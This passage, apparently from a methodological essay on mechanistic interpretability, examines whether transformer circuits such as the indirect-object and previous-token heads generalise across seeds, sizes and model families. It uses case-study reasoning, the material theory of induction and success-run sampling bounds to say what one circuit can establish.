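Small arithmetic networks can't show how often language models with the same architecture and training data form different circuits. Group arithmetic has a short list of mathematically natural solutions, while there is no such list for choosing the right name in a sentence. Training on a single task may also favour cleaner circuits than those in a language model, which has to use the same components for many tasks. Both differences could make language models vary more than arithmetic networks. But language models are trained on far more varied data, which might rule out some alternative circuits.

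Language models may not use the algorithm found in a toy network to solve the same problem. Darade and Thorat point to evidence that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. Methods are also harder to check in larger models. Stander and colleagues could test every input and already knew the mathematics of the task, but still needed extensive work to understand why their conclusions differed from those of Chughtai's group.

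Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their results apply to language models. They suggested testing this by looking for the indirect-object circuit in language models that differ only in their random seeds and checking whether the same mechanism appears in each.

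## The same behaviour in different language models

Chughtai and colleagues suggested looking for the indirect-object circuit in several language models, which requires a way to recognise it in a second model. Matching heads by number won't work, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to their nouns, and reports them as heads 4.1 and 4.2. If someone trained the model again from a different seed, there would be no reason to expect heads 4.1 and 4.2 to have that function. The layer number does mean something, since layers run in order.

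### Five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar problem because no two brains are wired alike, so they compare cells by several properties, such as gene expression, connections and firing patterns. Trott borrows this approach and proposes five axes along which the components of two models can correspond. The example claims below apply his axes to previous-token heads.

| Axis | What the models share | Example claim |
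|---|---|---|
| Function | What the component does | Every model tested has heads that pass on the identity of the previous token |
| Position | The layer, or the relative depth | These heads are about halfway through each model |
| Development | When the component forms in training | These heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | How it connects to other components | Induction heads in later layers read from these heads |
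| Configuration | Its geometry in weight or activation space | The weights of these heads lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott considers function the only axis on which two circuits must agree to count as doing the same thing. Two models could perform the same operation in different layers, or learn it at different times. Agreement on the other axes makes a match more convincing, and a pattern in the disagreements can show what depends on a model's size or training.

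### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested development and position on previous-token heads because they are simple and useful enough to occur even in very small models. He used nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), 36 model instances in all. At 16 points in training, he ran each one on ten English stories and scored every head by

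R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i → i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A is the attention from token i to the token before it, and the sum starts at the second token. A score of 0.8 means that the head gives 80% of its attention to the previous token on average.

The highest score in each model rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in these scores across all sizes and seeds. Much of that variance is the difference between checkpoints before and after the heads formed, but the fit would have been poor if the models had formed them at very different times. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the test could easily miss small differences in timing. In larger models, the scores started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher.

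The heads' locations were less regular. In Pythia-14M, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Their relative depth was only loosely consistent across the four model sizes, with some tendency towards the middle layers.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied the positions of all attention heads rather than one type. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller GPT-style models and five copies of GPT-2 small, each from different starting weights. For every head in one copy, they found the head in another copy with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the best matches within the same layer had an average similarity of 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. When they allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched one at a similar depth, although heads in the middle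 layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

These results fit Trott's if position means approximate depth, since a head that can form in either layer 3 or layer 4 still forms in the same region of the model. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, which makes a close match easier to find and the high scores there less informative. In deeper layers, the heads that varied most between copies tended to have more influence than others in the same layer, so the variation isn't confined to heads with little influence. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that handles weight decay separately, made heads substantially more stable. Training choices that few circuit studies consider may therefore affect how far a layer-level finding carries over.

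The main limitation of Trott's study is that he measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. He calls the attention pattern necessary but not sufficient for establishing that a head has this function. His result is good evidence that an attention pattern develops on a regular schedule, but testing whether the heads also have the same causal role requires interventions.

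### The indirect-object circuit within one family

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already used interventions to compare Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. They traced circuits for four tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to refer back to a named person. They used EAP-IG and the usual 80% threshold to find a circuit at each checkpoint.

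Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and the heads involved formed at about the same time. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Olsson and colleagues saw similar timing for induction heads in other models.

Individual heads changed roles during training, so a head's number is not a reliable label for its function even within one training run. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, until near the end of training, when its score fell and head 11.0's rose.

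Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm for the name task survived these changes. They worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M, then used path patching to measure each of its three steps at many checkpoints and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. To measure how much the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, for example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' input to them and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head upstream of the name movers. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer, and they changed little after the circuit had formed.

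The circuits differed in detail. The one in Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate token heads found in larger models' circuits. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small hurt performance on the task, whereas their counterparts in Pythia helped. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.60 to 0.90, depending on the task.

This is fairly strong evidence that Pythia models share the functions and connections in this circuit, but the test is biased towards finding the known algorithm. At each checkpoint, the researchers included only heads that behaved like one of the expected types and whose ablation hurt performance. The share is also just above 50%, so other routes may contribute. The researchers warn that all the models come from one family with the same training set-up, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

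### The name task in three model families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports results for the name task on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion of its parameters for each token, similar to the other two models. Xu selected heads by the attention pattern expected of each type in the original circuit, mean-ablated each group, and counted how often the model's top prediction was still the right name. The table gives the change in percentage points.

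| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The group of heads whose ablation does the most damage is different in each model. In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads that attend most selectively to the right name slightly improved accuracy, so their attention pattern was a poor guide to their role.

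The differences between the models may be smaller than they appear in the table, because accuracy is a coarse measure. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE hardly changed its top prediction but reduced the mean logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models by at least one of the two measures. In Pythia 1B, ablating the name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, reversing the average preference. The effect of removing one group may therefore depend on whether other heads compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

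Compensation could also explain the apparent conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers were important in Pythia models both smaller and larger than this one. The two studies may have tested different heads, because Tigges and colleagues chose heads partly by the effect of ablating them, while Xu chose these groups by attention pattern alone.

Xu's results come from a single sentence frame. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, compared with over 99% in the study by Wang and colleagues, which is a reason for caution about the set-up. The results show that the effect of ablating one head type differs between these models, but they are weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms.

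### Comparing numbers in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% correctly, so differences in ability cannot explain differences in mechanism. The researchers made corrupted prompts by swapping the two numbers, which reverses the correct answer. They then patched each attention head's clean output at the last token into the corrupted run and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored.

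| Model | Top head | Share restored | Share restored by second head | Relative depth of top head | Answer visible before that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 61% | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 67% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 61% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 64% | No |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 47% | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 60% | Yes |

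The last column comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. In the Qwen models, "yes" and "no" prompts were not separated along the two main directions in the residual stream entering the top head's layer, but they were in the stream leaving it. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads in this layer produce the signal. In Llama, the two kinds of prompt were already separate by layer 13, two layers before the top head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the top head. The top heads in Llama and Gemma therefore seem to amplify an existing signal that many components produce.

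The four Qwen models are similar in function and relative depth, but the evidence on connections is more uneven. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 feeds both important heads in layer 24, and in Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 feeds both important heads in layer 17. Path patching through these connections restored 0.10 to 0.25 of the logit difference. The strongest connections in the two larger models restored only 0.02 and 0.06. Bhardia and colleagues describe a structure common to all four models, but their figures support it well only in the two smallest.

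The contrast with the other families is also less clear than the paper's conclusion implies. According to the paper, no small set of heads stands out in Llama or Gemma. This fits Gemma's scores, but Llama's top head restores more than twice as much as its second, a wider gap than in any of the Qwen models. The case for a different mechanism in Llama therefore rests mainly on the principal components. These can miss a signal in directions where activations vary little, so Qwen's residual stream might contain the answer earlier than the plots show.

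The researchers did not run path patching on Llama or Gemma because they had no clear set of heads to start from, and they acknowledge that these models could contain a highly distributed circuit. These are also the two largest models and the only two labelled as instruction-tuned, so they differ from the others in more than model family. In all six models, changing the activation at the first digit of either number affected the answer. The relevant information therefore enters at the same place in each model, but this result gives little evidence about the route it takes from there.

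### Shared subspaces instead of shared heads

If heads vary so much between models, it may be better to compare models without regard to their heads. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for an "algorithmic core", a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the information necessary for a task, regardless of which heads write to it.

Extracting a core at one layer takes two sets of measurements. The matrix H records how the activations vary across prompts, with one row per prompt. The matrix J records how much the score for the answer would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. Singular value decomposition splits their product into ranked components:

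HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

The core is the subspace spanned by the top r components after Hᵀ maps them back to activation space. A direction ranks highly only if the activations vary along it and the answer depends on it. Schiffman then tests the core by keeping only the part of the activation inside it, removing that part, and flipping it to the opposite side of its average.

For the name task, Schiffman used GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in which name occurred twice, such as "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to" after the same opening. A core at the last token alone was enough to preserve the answer, and flipping it reversed the answer. But removing it left performance mostly intact, so the models must also have carried the information elsewhere.

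Schiffman therefore extracted a pair of cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last token. Together the two cores had 16 to 143 dimensions, and the core at the repeated name was always in an earlier layer than the one at the last token. Schiffman chose the layers and sizes on 165 sentence frames and tested the cores on 27 other frames with 40 new names. The score is AUC, which is 1 if the model always separates the two possible answers correctly, 0.5 at chance and 0 if it always reverses them.

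| Test on new frames and names | Ideal score | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores | 1 | Above 0.99 |
| Flip either core alone | 0 | Below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.5 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

The cores clearly generalise to new sentences, which is a stricter test than most circuits have had, but the removal test gave the weakest result. Schiffman chose core sizes that brought the score after removal down to 0.55 or less on the original frames, but only GPT-2 Medium stayed below that level on the new ones. The other five models kept some ability to choose the right name, so their cores are incomplete. Removal is also the more informative test, because keeping ordinary principal components of the same size preserved the answer almost as well as keeping the cores, but removing them did less damage.

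Cores from different models have no common coordinates, so Schiffman compared them with canonical correlation analysis, which finds a combination of coordinates in each core so that the two combinations rise and fall together over the same prompts. Because the method searches for the best match, even unrelated data can give a positive correlation. Schiffman compared only the cores at the last token, after removing the effects of the template and the task variables. The three leading correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52 across pairs of models, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when Schiffman shuffled the prompts.

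The gap is too large to be an artefact of the search. But these are the cores that the models could mostly do without. Removing the task variables also ensures that the correlations don't merely reflect the right answer, but it leaves unclear whether the remaining agreement has anything to do with choosing a name.

The link between the two sites is better evidence of shared routing. For each model, Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the core's state at the last token from its state at the repeated name. When he swapped the state at the repeated name between the two prompts of a pair, each model's own matrix predicted an average of 77% of the resulting change at the last token. A matrix from another model, translated through a linear map between the cores, predicted 60%, but only about 0% when the map was shuffled.

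Some of this agreement follows from the task. The prompts in a pair are identical up to the repeated name, so every model has to carry information from that word to the end of the sentence, directly or through later words. The architecture does not require that a small linear link describe how this information moves, or that the link work in another model family after translation. The link's success in another family is therefore a real similarity between the models, but it concerns what information arrives and in what form. Two models could share this similarity while using entirely different heads, as Schiffman accepts.

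The models were more alike on a simpler task, subject–verb agreement. A single direction controlled the choice of verb in all six models. Their positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

### Coverage of the five axes

These studies support different axes, and a dash in the table means that a study provides no direct evidence.

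| Study | Function | Position | Development | Relation | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | Attention pattern only | Weak | Strong | – | – |
| Bali and colleagues | Attention pattern only | Similar depth, weaker in middle layers | – | – | – |
| Tigges and colleagues | Strong within Pythia | – | Strong within Pythia | Moderate within Pythia | – |
| Xu | Mixed across families | – | – | – | – |
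| Bhardia and colleagues | Strong within Qwen, weak across families | Similar depth within Qwen | – | Moderate in two Qwen models | – |
| Schiffman | Strong across families | Same order, varying depth | – | Moderate across families | Moderate, in activations only |

Function looks more universal in Schiffman's study than in those of Xu and of Bhardia and colleagues, partly because the studies define function differently. A subspace that carries the repeated name can recur across models even if the heads that write to it do not. The evidence on development is limited because most of it comes from Pythia models trained on the same data. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads that may help resolve ambiguous words followed similar trajectories in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, but these models are also from the Pythia family. None of the six studies in the table tests whether heads with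 the same function have similar weights, which is the strictest form of configuration.

### Whether interpretability has to generalise

Researchers who only want to understand a particular model may not mind if its circuits fail to carry over to others. Trott considers this objection using a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes individual cases, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. He concedes that generalisability is not a concern if interpretability is idiographic, but replies that the field appears to be nomothetic, since finding universal circuits is one of its stated goals. He also repeats Olah and colleagues' point that universality would save a great deal of work.

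This answers the objection only for researchers who share that goal. Someone auditing one deployed model can reasonably study that model and make no claim about others. The auditor still has to generalise from the prompts tested to the prompts users will write, but doesn't need any of Trott's five axes to do that.

The objection would be stronger if software could quickly find the circuits in any new model, because nobody would then need to guess them from an old one. Trott replies that a theory of generalisability would still be valuable as a statement of what makes two models alike, and that researchers with circuits from thousands of models would need a vocabulary to describe what those circuits have in common. This is a persuasive case for the theory's scientific value, though an auditor could still manage without the theory.

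The automated alternative is not ready yet either. Li and Subramani found that two attribution methods can return largely different circuits for the same model, and Bhardia and colleagues could not identify a clear set of heads to trace in Llama or Gemma. Researchers therefore still use their knowledge of earlier models to guide the search in new ones. Tigges and colleagues used the head types from GPT-2 small to find a working circuit in Pythia. Xu also used them, but in Pythia 1B they led to name movers that the model did not need.

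## When one circuit can support a general claim

Tigges and colleagues used one circuit as a source of hypotheses about another model when they searched Pythia for the head types found in GPT-2 small. Researchers can use any circuit this way, and can also use it to prove that a mechanism exists or to refute a claim about all transformers. To support a claim about what most or all transformers do, they need to know more about the relevant family of circuits.

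### What one case establishes by itself

If a circuit study is correct, at least one trained transformer works in the way it describes. One model was enough to show that training can produce heads that turn attention away from a repeated name. But the study must be right about the intact model. The three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found for the name task shows only what those edges can do when everything else is set to zero.

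One case is also enough to refute a general claim. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that social science would benefit from more good case studies, partly because they are well suited to disproving general claims. Flyvbjerg borrows Karl Popper's example, in which a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, and adds that what looks white often turns out to be black on closer examination. In circuit research, the claim that every transformer learns in context with an induction head is false because some of Gibson and colleagues' networks used a task recognition head instead.

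One circuit can refute a claim about all models, but not a claim about most models. To refute the claim about all models, the circuit has to actually contradict it. Xu found that Pythia 1B did not need five of its name movers, but this doesn't refute the claim that name movers matter in every model, because other heads may have compensated for their loss.

Flyvbjerg argues that case studies can do more than suggest hypotheses, and cites the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who thought they were most valuable for testing theories. This defence applies only partly to neural networks. Flyvbjerg also holds that social science probably cannot produce predictive theory, and nobody can build fifty copies of a city that differ only by chance. Chughtai and colleagues did the equivalent with small networks, so interpretability researchers have less excuse for stopping at one network.

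### Uniform families

Some generalisations from a few samples are safe. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two arguments of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists routinely rely on the argument about bismuth, but the one about wax is weak.

According to Norton, facts about the subject matter, never the form of the argument, justify the step from "some" to "all". Bismuth is an element, and samples of one element generally have the same physical properties. This is also why one piece of copper wire is enough to establish that copper conducts electricity. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. There are exceptions even among elements, such as sulfur, which has several forms with different melting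 points.

The facts justify generalising some properties and not others. Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, gives the example of Marie Curie, who described the crystals of radium chloride in general terms although she had at first prepared only a few tenths of a gram. Other scientists accepted her description without hesitation, though they would not have concluded from the same samples that all radium chloride is in Paris.

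The safest generalisation about a circuit is from one copy of a network to another with the same weights. Everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same network, so a finding about one copy holds for all of them. A network retrained from a different seed shares only some properties with the original. For previous-token heads in Pythia, Trott's results justify generalising across seeds about when the heads form, but not about their exact layer.

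In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads pass on information about the repeated name, which makes the name mover heads attend to it less. Generalising this claim to other language models requires knowing that they pass on this information in the same way. The evidence within the Pythia family is favourable, but the evidence across model families is mixed, so nobody yet knows whether this one circuit can support a general claim.

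Norton adds that whether an inference is good depends on the facts, whatever a scientist believes about them. A researcher who assumes that transformers are uniform, and happens to be right, has inferred well but can't yet know it. Chemists can rely on one sample of an element because earlier chemists compared many samples of many elements. Researchers have yet to make most of the corresponding comparisons between circuits.

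### Properties that follow from the architecture

A general claim doesn't need a sample of models if it follows from how transformers are built. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions, so any such model that can do the name task must use them to carry information about the repeated name to the last position.

However, the argument doesn't determine which heads carry the information, how many steps the transfer takes, or whether the heads send the name's identity or its earlier position. GPT-2 small sends both, and nobody could have deduced that from the architecture. Researchers study circuits to find these details because the architecture leaves them open, so the architecture cannot justify generalising them.

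Small changes to the architecture can also make such a claim false. Induction takes two layers in a standard transformer, but Olsson and colleagues found that one layer was enough when they mixed each token's key with the previous token's key.

### Cases chosen because they are hard

A researcher can also look for a case in which the claim is unlikely to hold. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. It chose a single workplace that followed all the safety regulations. If solvents caused damage there, they probably also did at less careful workplaces. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. A "least likely" case like this one is suited to confirming a claim, while a "most likely" case, where the claim should hold if it holds anywhere, is suited to refuting one.

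This reasoning works only if the researcher knows what makes a case hard. Workplaces can be ranked by solvent exposure because more exposure should do more harm. Flyvbjerg concedes that there is no general method for identifying critical cases, and he misjudged one himself. He studied urban planning in Aalborg because rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If planning gave way to power there, it would most likely do so in the rest of the country. Halfway through the study, he realised that Aalborg's Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much stronger than those in other cities, so weak planning in Aalborg would not have implied weak planning elsewhere.

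A similar mistake in the history of induction heads was to assume that a model copies ordinary words with the same heads it relies on to copy repeated random tokens. Random tokens look like the hardest test of copying, because neither meaning nor grammar helps to predict the next one, so a model that can copy them can probably copy ordinary words too. But in Llama-2-7B, the heads that copy random tokens are not needed for lists of English words, because concept heads can copy those. An easier input may give the model additional ways to reach the answer, so success on a hard case is better evidence of what a model can do in general than of how it does it.

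Critical cases are more useful for refuting claims about mechanisms. If similarly trained networks always learned the same circuit, this should be easiest to see in tiny networks with the same architecture, data and task. Chughtai and colleagues found that such networks used different representations, which is evidence against the claim for larger networks too. It is debatable whether tiny networks are the easiest case, since language models might vary less.

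Success in a favourable case, by contrast, gives very little support to a general claim. For example, the binding-ID account worked on lists of two or three pairs, but this did not indicate how well it would work on longer lists.

### How many circuits a random sample needs

If none of these premises is available, a researcher can draw circuits from the family at random and count how many have the property. Suppose that a share p of the family has it. The probability that all n circuits in a random sample have it is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the share at which this probability equals 5%:

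pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share were any lower, an unbroken run of n successes would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Circuits examined, all with the property | Lower bound on the family's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Finding a property in one circuit is compatible with a family in which 19 out of 20 members lack it. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the family has the property, a researcher would need to find it in every one of 59 randomly sampled circuits, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4.

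Quality engineers use this formula to decide how many items to test. Jose (2023, *Quality Digest*) gives the same figure of 59, and 22 for 90% confidence that at least 90% of items pass. If one of ten circuits tested lacks the property, the bound falls from 74% to 61%, and reaching 95% with one exception takes 93 circuits instead of 59.

Engineers call an unbroken series of successes a success run. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) also develops a Bayesian version, which starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The bound then becomes 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), as if the researcher had already seen one success, so a single circuit gives a bound of 22%. Under the same assumption, the probability that the next circuit will have the property is one-half before anyone has examined a circuit, and one success raises it only to two-thirds.

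Random sampling is realistic when the family consists of training runs, because researchers can choose the seeds at random. In 126 of the 128 networks that Stander and colleagues trained on S₅, removing the neurons that failed the coset test didn't change accuracy. If we treat these networks as random draws, the lower bound on the share of such networks for which this holds is about 95%. This supports a strong general claim, but only about networks with the same design, task and training method.

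### Counting prompts as circuits

A study that runs a thousand prompts through one circuit still has a sample of only one circuit. If the circuit answers all 1,000 randomly chosen prompts correctly, the lower bound on the share of prompts of that kind it gets right is 99.7%, but the lower bound on the share of circuits in the family that work the same way is still 5%. Similarly, a chemist who melts the same piece of wax a thousand times learns its melting point precisely but learns almost nothing about other waxes.

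Average scores behave in the same way. Suppose a researcher tests n randomly chosen circuits on m prompts each and wants to estimate the family's average score. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the error in the estimate, is

√(s_c²/n + s_p²/(nm))

where s_c is the standard deviation between circuits and s_p the standard deviation between prompts within a circuit. Take invented values of 0.2 for s_c and 0.3 for s_p. With one circuit and 10 prompts, the standard error is 0.22. Increasing the number of prompts to 1,000 reduces it only to 0.20, but spreading the same 1,000 prompts over ten circuits reduces it to 0.06. A researcher with one circuit also has no way to estimate s_c, and so can't tell how large the error is.

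For some claims, the prompt is the right unit to count. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 prompts built from 15 templates, so they examined a great many of the circuits that GPT-2 small uses on those templates. For a claim about other sentence frames, however, their sample is closer to 15 independent cases than to 3,000.

Related models raise the same difficulty. Three of Schiffman's six models are different sizes of GPT-2, so the effective number of independent models is less than six. Six independent draws from a family of language models would give a bound of 61% for a property they all share.

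### Why the well-known circuits are not a random sample

Researchers have mostly chosen circuits they expected to be able to trace. Sharkey and colleagues call this "Streetlight Interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They point out that the tasks studied so far were deliberately simple to define and analyse, and that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have been less successful. Researchers also usually start with a behaviour the model performs reliably, which excludes whatever it does badly.

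An invented example shows how much such selection can distort a count. Suppose 30% of a model's behaviours depend on a short chain of attention heads and the other 70% on more diffuse circuits. Researchers successfully trace 80% of the short chains and 10% of the rest, and they publish only their successes. For every 100 behaviours they attempt, they publish 24 short chains and seven other circuits, so 77% of published circuits are short chains.

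Ten circuits drawn at random from this literature would all be short chains about 8% of the time, compared with about six times in a million for ten drawn at random from the model's behaviours. A reader who applied the formula to the ten published circuits would conclude that at least 74% of behaviours use short chains, when the true figure is 30%. Publishing more circuits selected the same way wouldn't correct this error, because the proportion of short chains among them would settle at 77%.

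It is hard to do better because nobody can yet sample from all the circuits in transformers, since there is no list of all the behaviours of a language model. Seeds are easy to sample, and prompts are fairly easy, at least from a fixed set of templates.

### The case for model organisms

Detailed work on a few networks can still be a good strategy. Biologists have learned a great deal by concentrating on a few model organisms, such as *E. coli*, fruit flies and mice. Sharkey and colleagues defend the same approach in interpretability. Researchers who study the same network can check new results against earlier ones and build up tools and experimental methods that make rigorous tests easier. They can then apply what they have learned to other systems.

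The name circuit in GPT-2 small supports this defence. Nainani and colleagues found that ablation could make the circuit outperform the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit missed most of the model's errors. Both groups relied on a circuit that had been published in enough detail to test. If each had traced a new circuit in a new model, these weaknesses might have gone unnoticed. Similarly, Flyvbjerg considers a discipline ineffective without exemplars, the concrete pieces of work it uses as models.

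Sharkey and colleagues say an ideal model organism would be open source, cheap to use and representative of a broad range of systems. Its training would be replicable, with open data, and there would be several versions trained from different seeds. They found no consensus on which networks to use. Researchers have mostly relied on networks such as GPT-2 and the small transformer that does modular addition, which meet only some of these criteria. The Pythia models meet more because their training text is public and several sizes were trained with multiple seeds.

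A general claim depends above all on whether the network studied is representative, and researchers can find that out only by studying other networks. Biologists who study mice have an independent reason to expect similarities with humans, because the two species share ancestors. Language models share a basic architecture, a training objective and much of their training text. These may well lead to similar circuits, but researchers can't assume so, because results across model families are mixed.

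Sharkey and colleagues also identify two risks. The field could accumulate statements that are true of particular networks' structure but have no immediate practical use. It could also encourage methods that fail in the more realistic settings that matter for safety, by concentrating on toy models or on selected subtasks in larger models. Testing every possible input, as researchers can do with group arithmetic, clearly doesn't scale. Sharkey and colleagues recommend pursuing scientific and engineering goals at the same time.

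### Searching for what stays the same

A family can vary in its components and still be uniform at a more abstract level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists principles for moving from observations to claims about mechanisms, and the last is to search for such invariants. The principles are numbered from zero because the first applies to all the others. The examples in the table come from the circuit studies described above.

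| Principle | What researchers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask how far the result depends on the way they measured it | Faithfulness changes with the type of ablation |
| 1 | Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis | Name-task circuits share heads but differ in the signals between them |
| 2 | Distinguish information that is present from information the model uses | The quotient is readable at the D token, but only the digit position affects the answer |
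| 3 | Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role | Removing a head also changes what the backup heads do |
| 4 | Find out how the roles depend on each other | S-inhibition heads change where name movers attend |
| 5 | Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the unit | Frequencies vary between modular-addition networks, but combining several waves is common |

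Hu and colleagues illustrate several of these principles with an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss had disturbed downstream regions, so the immediate effect was poor evidence of what the silenced region did.

Researchers silenced part of the motor cortex on one side of the brain in mice preparing a movement, and its preparatory activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other through the connection between them. Silencing only one side would not have revealed this, just as ablating one of two redundant paths in a transformer can leave the answer unchanged.

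Researchers search for invariants by varying the conditions and recording which parts of an explanation still hold. If the heads change but the algorithm does not, the algorithm is the better subject for a general claim. Hu and colleagues mention similar evidence from sparse autoencoders, whose individual features may be unstable between training runs even though the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. The results of this search may support the original level of description, a more abstract one, or several at once, and researchers may need to return to the earlier questions. Hu and colleagues therefore present the principles as a cycle and say that a single study may address only some of them.

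Their main examples of an invariant algorithm come from Tigges and colleagues, who studied circuits across training and model size, and Merullo and colleagues, who compared circuits across tasks. Both are weaker evidence than this use implies, because Tigges and colleagues considered only the head types they expected, and Merullo and colleagues chose a favourable pair of tasks.

Invariants can also be too easy to find, because almost any description will hold everywhere if it is vague enough. An invariant is informative only if it could have failed to hold. The fact that information about the repeated name reaches the last token is not informative, because it follows from the architecture. Schiffman's linear link between those two tokens meets this condition, and it partly carried over from one model to another.

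Hu and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the evidence, particularly from a model to the outside world, but they don't say how many conditions a search for invariants should cover. The sampling formula still applies to such a search. Darade and Thorat found the same 17 connections in three networks with different seeds, and three successes give a lower bound of only 37%. Even that is too high, because the formula assumes that researchers specify the property before they look. Darade and Thorat picked out the 17 connections because all three networks shared them, so only new networks could provide an independent test.

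## How to word and test a claim about a family of circuits

A researcher can write down a general claim first and then look for circuits that could contradict it, to avoid fitting the claim to circuits already examined. This takes eight steps.

1. Name the family of circuits and the unit the study counts, such as prompts, circuit types, training runs or models.
2. Decide how similar two circuits must be to count as the same mechanism.
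3. Choose circuit types that differ in ways that could make the claim false.
4. Run every circuit on every set of prompts.
5. Compare each ablation with ablations of random parts of the same size and of another task's circuit.
6. Repeat the search with other training seeds and another discovery method.
7. Set some circuit types aside, predict the results for them, and only then run the tests.
8. Report every failure, including searches that found no usable circuit.

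### Naming the family and fixing the criterion

A claim about "circuits like this one" has no clear limits, so its author can dismiss any exception as a different sort of circuit. A usable family has a membership rule, such as "circuits that Pythia models use for tasks whose answer is a word in the prompt". Anyone can then check whether a circuit from a new task or model belongs. It also matters whether the claim counts circuits or models, because studying four tasks in each of three models gives 12 circuits but only three models.

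Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, shows how much can depend on the definition of "the same circuit". Sun gave Gemma-2-2B addition problems and divided them into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each group, Sun scored all of the model's roughly 79,000 edges instead of selecting a few of them. An edge's score is

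c(e) = average over prompts of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

where L is a performance metric. Two groups use equivalent circuits if the rank correlation between their edge scores reaches a threshold α. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups rank the edges in the same order.

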